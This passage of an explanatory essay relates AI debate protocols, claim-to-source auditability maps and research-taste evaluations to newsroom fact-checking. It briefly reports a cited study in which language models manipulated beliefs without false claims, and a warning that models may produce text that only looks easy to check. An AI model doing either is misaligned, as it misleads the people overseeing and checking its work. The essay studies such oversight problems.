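The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of many reports as well as a single one. The tolerance for an average of N reports is the tolerance for one report divided by √N. If the judge accepted an error of 10 points in one report, she would accept an average lean of only 1 point over 100 reports. This protects her better but takes more work. A newspaper could similarly read 100 debates about the council together and check whether the evidence always favours the same side. But nobody can look up how often a fair debater would have mentioned the roof repairs, whereas the judge in the mathematical model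 can sample the correct probability for each step.

These results are proofs about what a record can convey, so they don't show that anybody was misled. In the model, the extra information is accurate. Holland and colleagues mention that a debater could instead try to distort the judge's beliefs, but they don't analyse that case. They cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

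An editor could widen the question from "Did visits fall by a third?" to "Does this paragraph give readers an accurate idea of why visits fell?" The opponent would then have a reason to bring up the repairs. But this question would be harder to settle, because two careful editors could read the same documents and disagree.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Suppose the claimed saving of $400,000 is calculated in a spreadsheet with 200 lines, one of which is badly wrong. If the opponent knows which line it is, the judge can check it in a minute. But if the opponent only suspects that the total is too high, splitting the spreadsheet in half doesn't help, because it can't tell which half contains the mistake. It could name 20 lines at random, but the judge would need a long time to check them, and the wrong line would be among them only a tenth of the time. The other debater can defend every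 line in detail and seem better informed.

Holland and colleagues describe a version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that arguments are stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging the individual steps don't overturn the conclusion. Nobody can be sure that arguments about a council's budget forecast meet that condition.

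An editor who can't follow the argument for the $400,000 figure can attribute it to the council's budget office, say that the paper couldn't confirm it, or leave it out. These options fail only when the claim is the whole story, as it would be in an investigation of the council's accounts. An AI developer who needs to know whether a powerful system's plan is safe has fewer ways to avoid the question.

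### Judgements without a right answer

Unlike the spreadsheet, judgments of fairness and news value contain no wrong line that a checker could find, even with unlimited time. Research proposals raise the same difficulty, since nobody knows in advance which of two projects will be more useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models judge such proposals as experienced AI safety researchers do.

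The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6. For each set, four researchers scored the proposals alone on a scale of one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The researchers' agreement about which of two proposals was better depended heavily on which judgements Baig and colleagues counted:

| Judgements counted | Estimated agreement with researchers from the other pair |
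|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Before they talked, the experts barely agreed more often than the 50% expected by chance. On the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

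The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The 77% covers only the pairs on which people were most likely to agree. For an editor, the 53% may be more relevant. If two editors ranked the day's stories separately and agreed that rarely, a model that matched one of them would often contradict the other, and neither editor could show that the model was wrong.

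Models do much better when somebody can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well they choose and interpret experiments, and scores the results. It compared them with 24 researchers who had experience in the field of their task and were paid to read up on it for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers had the same computing power and time as the AI systems, and the same model to write their code. The best model still beat the expert baseline, the best human attempt at each task.

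*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same contrast within one test in political science. It compared AI models with a leading political scientist's published work. The latest models did better at designing studies but seldom chose better research questions. A model might similarly be good at planning how to check the library's figures and poor at deciding whether the closure deserves a story. This is only an analogy, since neither test involved journalists.

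Debate can't supply the missing answer. If an editor changes her mind about the front page after hearing two AI systems argue, nobody can tell whether they improved her judgement or just persuaded her. She can still use their arguments to find points she hadn't considered, as long as nobody records the result as a verdict. A checker can also handle some parts of fairness that have definite answers, such as whether the reporter asked the council for comment and whether the article includes Ruiz's reason for the closure.

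### Text that is easier to check

A writing model could save checkers much of their searching by showing where each claim came from. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) propose that AI-written reports come with a map that lists every claim separately and links it to a particular passage, number or log entry. Each link has a type, which shows, for example, whether a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or replaces an older source. The map also records which claims depend on which others.

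In their invented example, an AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a test, beating the previous score of 52.3 by 5.8 points. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer who reruns the method uses about 40 minutes of computing time, gets 58.1 again and misses the problem. With a map, the reviewer can compare the two test versions in about three seconds.

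The library sentence has the same structure. A map would list 90,000 visits in 2019 as one claim, 63,000 last year as another, and the 30% fall as a third that depends on both. If the map also recorded how many months each figure covers, an editor could find the problem without a debate, because she would see that one figure covers twelve months and the other eight.

Qian and Ge also want each report to state what checking it costs, in three parts:

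- Representation cost is the effort of making the text checkable, such as building the map.
- Checking cost is the time and money spent on the checks themselves.
- Trust cost is the effort of finding out whether the checks are reliable and cover what matters.

Suppose links to passages cut a check from 15 minutes to 4, and checking that the links are accurate takes another minute. The four checkers could then cover 288 items a day instead of 96. If a machine built the maps at little cost, this would help more than doubling the staff. These times are invented. The numbers in Qian and Ge's example are too, because Qian and Ge are proposing a research programme and haven't built a system.

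They also propose research on how to spend a fixed budget for checks. A program would select claims for a quick comparison, a full recalculation or review by a person, and researchers would compare this method with checking everything, choosing claims at random and choosing the most uncertain ones. That would address the selection problem directly. A map might help too, because 11 minutes are better used checking a claim that many others depend on than one that stands alone.

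The drawback is that the same model writes both the text and the map. Qian and Ge warn that models may learn to produce text that looks easy to check without being any more accurate, even if nobody intends to deceive. Models will supply links if readers and editors reward articles full of them. Readers and editors may then check a wrong quotation less carefully if it links to a real page of minutes. For subjective claims, Qian and Ge accept that a map can show where a judgement came from and whether the writer followed the rules, but not whether the judgement is right.

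Lee and colleagues saw some of these problems when five students tried a simple version of their food-science tool, which showed a chatbot's answer beside tables of evidence. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors, for instance by reversing the meaning of positive and negative correlations. The students tended to start from the answer and trust the tables too much. Some faults were hard to see because they were omissions. When somebody asked why spinach is good for gout, the table listed gout but not spinach, because the system had never looked spinach up.

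The finished tool shows the evidence before the answer and lets users open the sentence in the original paper. Lee and colleagues saw people inspect the evidence before revealing the answer, and some traced errors to their source. The study had only six participants and no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how many more errors the design catches. A newsroom could easily try the same approach by showing an editor the page of minutes before the summary of the vote.

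### What a newsroom trial would need

VG's second model already works as a critic, but its rejection rate doesn't show how many errors a journalist would have caught without it. A newsroom could measure this by adapting the procedure that Qian and Ge recommend for testing their maps. It would set the checkers' time in advance and give them a mix of articles with planted errors and untouched ones. Some checkers would use the second model and others would not. The newsroom could then compare their findings with the planted errors, which it would have to remove before publication.

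A trial would also have to count the sound claims that checkers reject and measure the time they spend. It would have to include some ordinary errors from past articles, because planted ones may be easier to spot. The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Each group would need to judge about 350 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, or somewhat more if a few people judged most of them. At 11 minutes a claim, the two groups would need about 130 hours in total, or five to six days' work for the four checkers.
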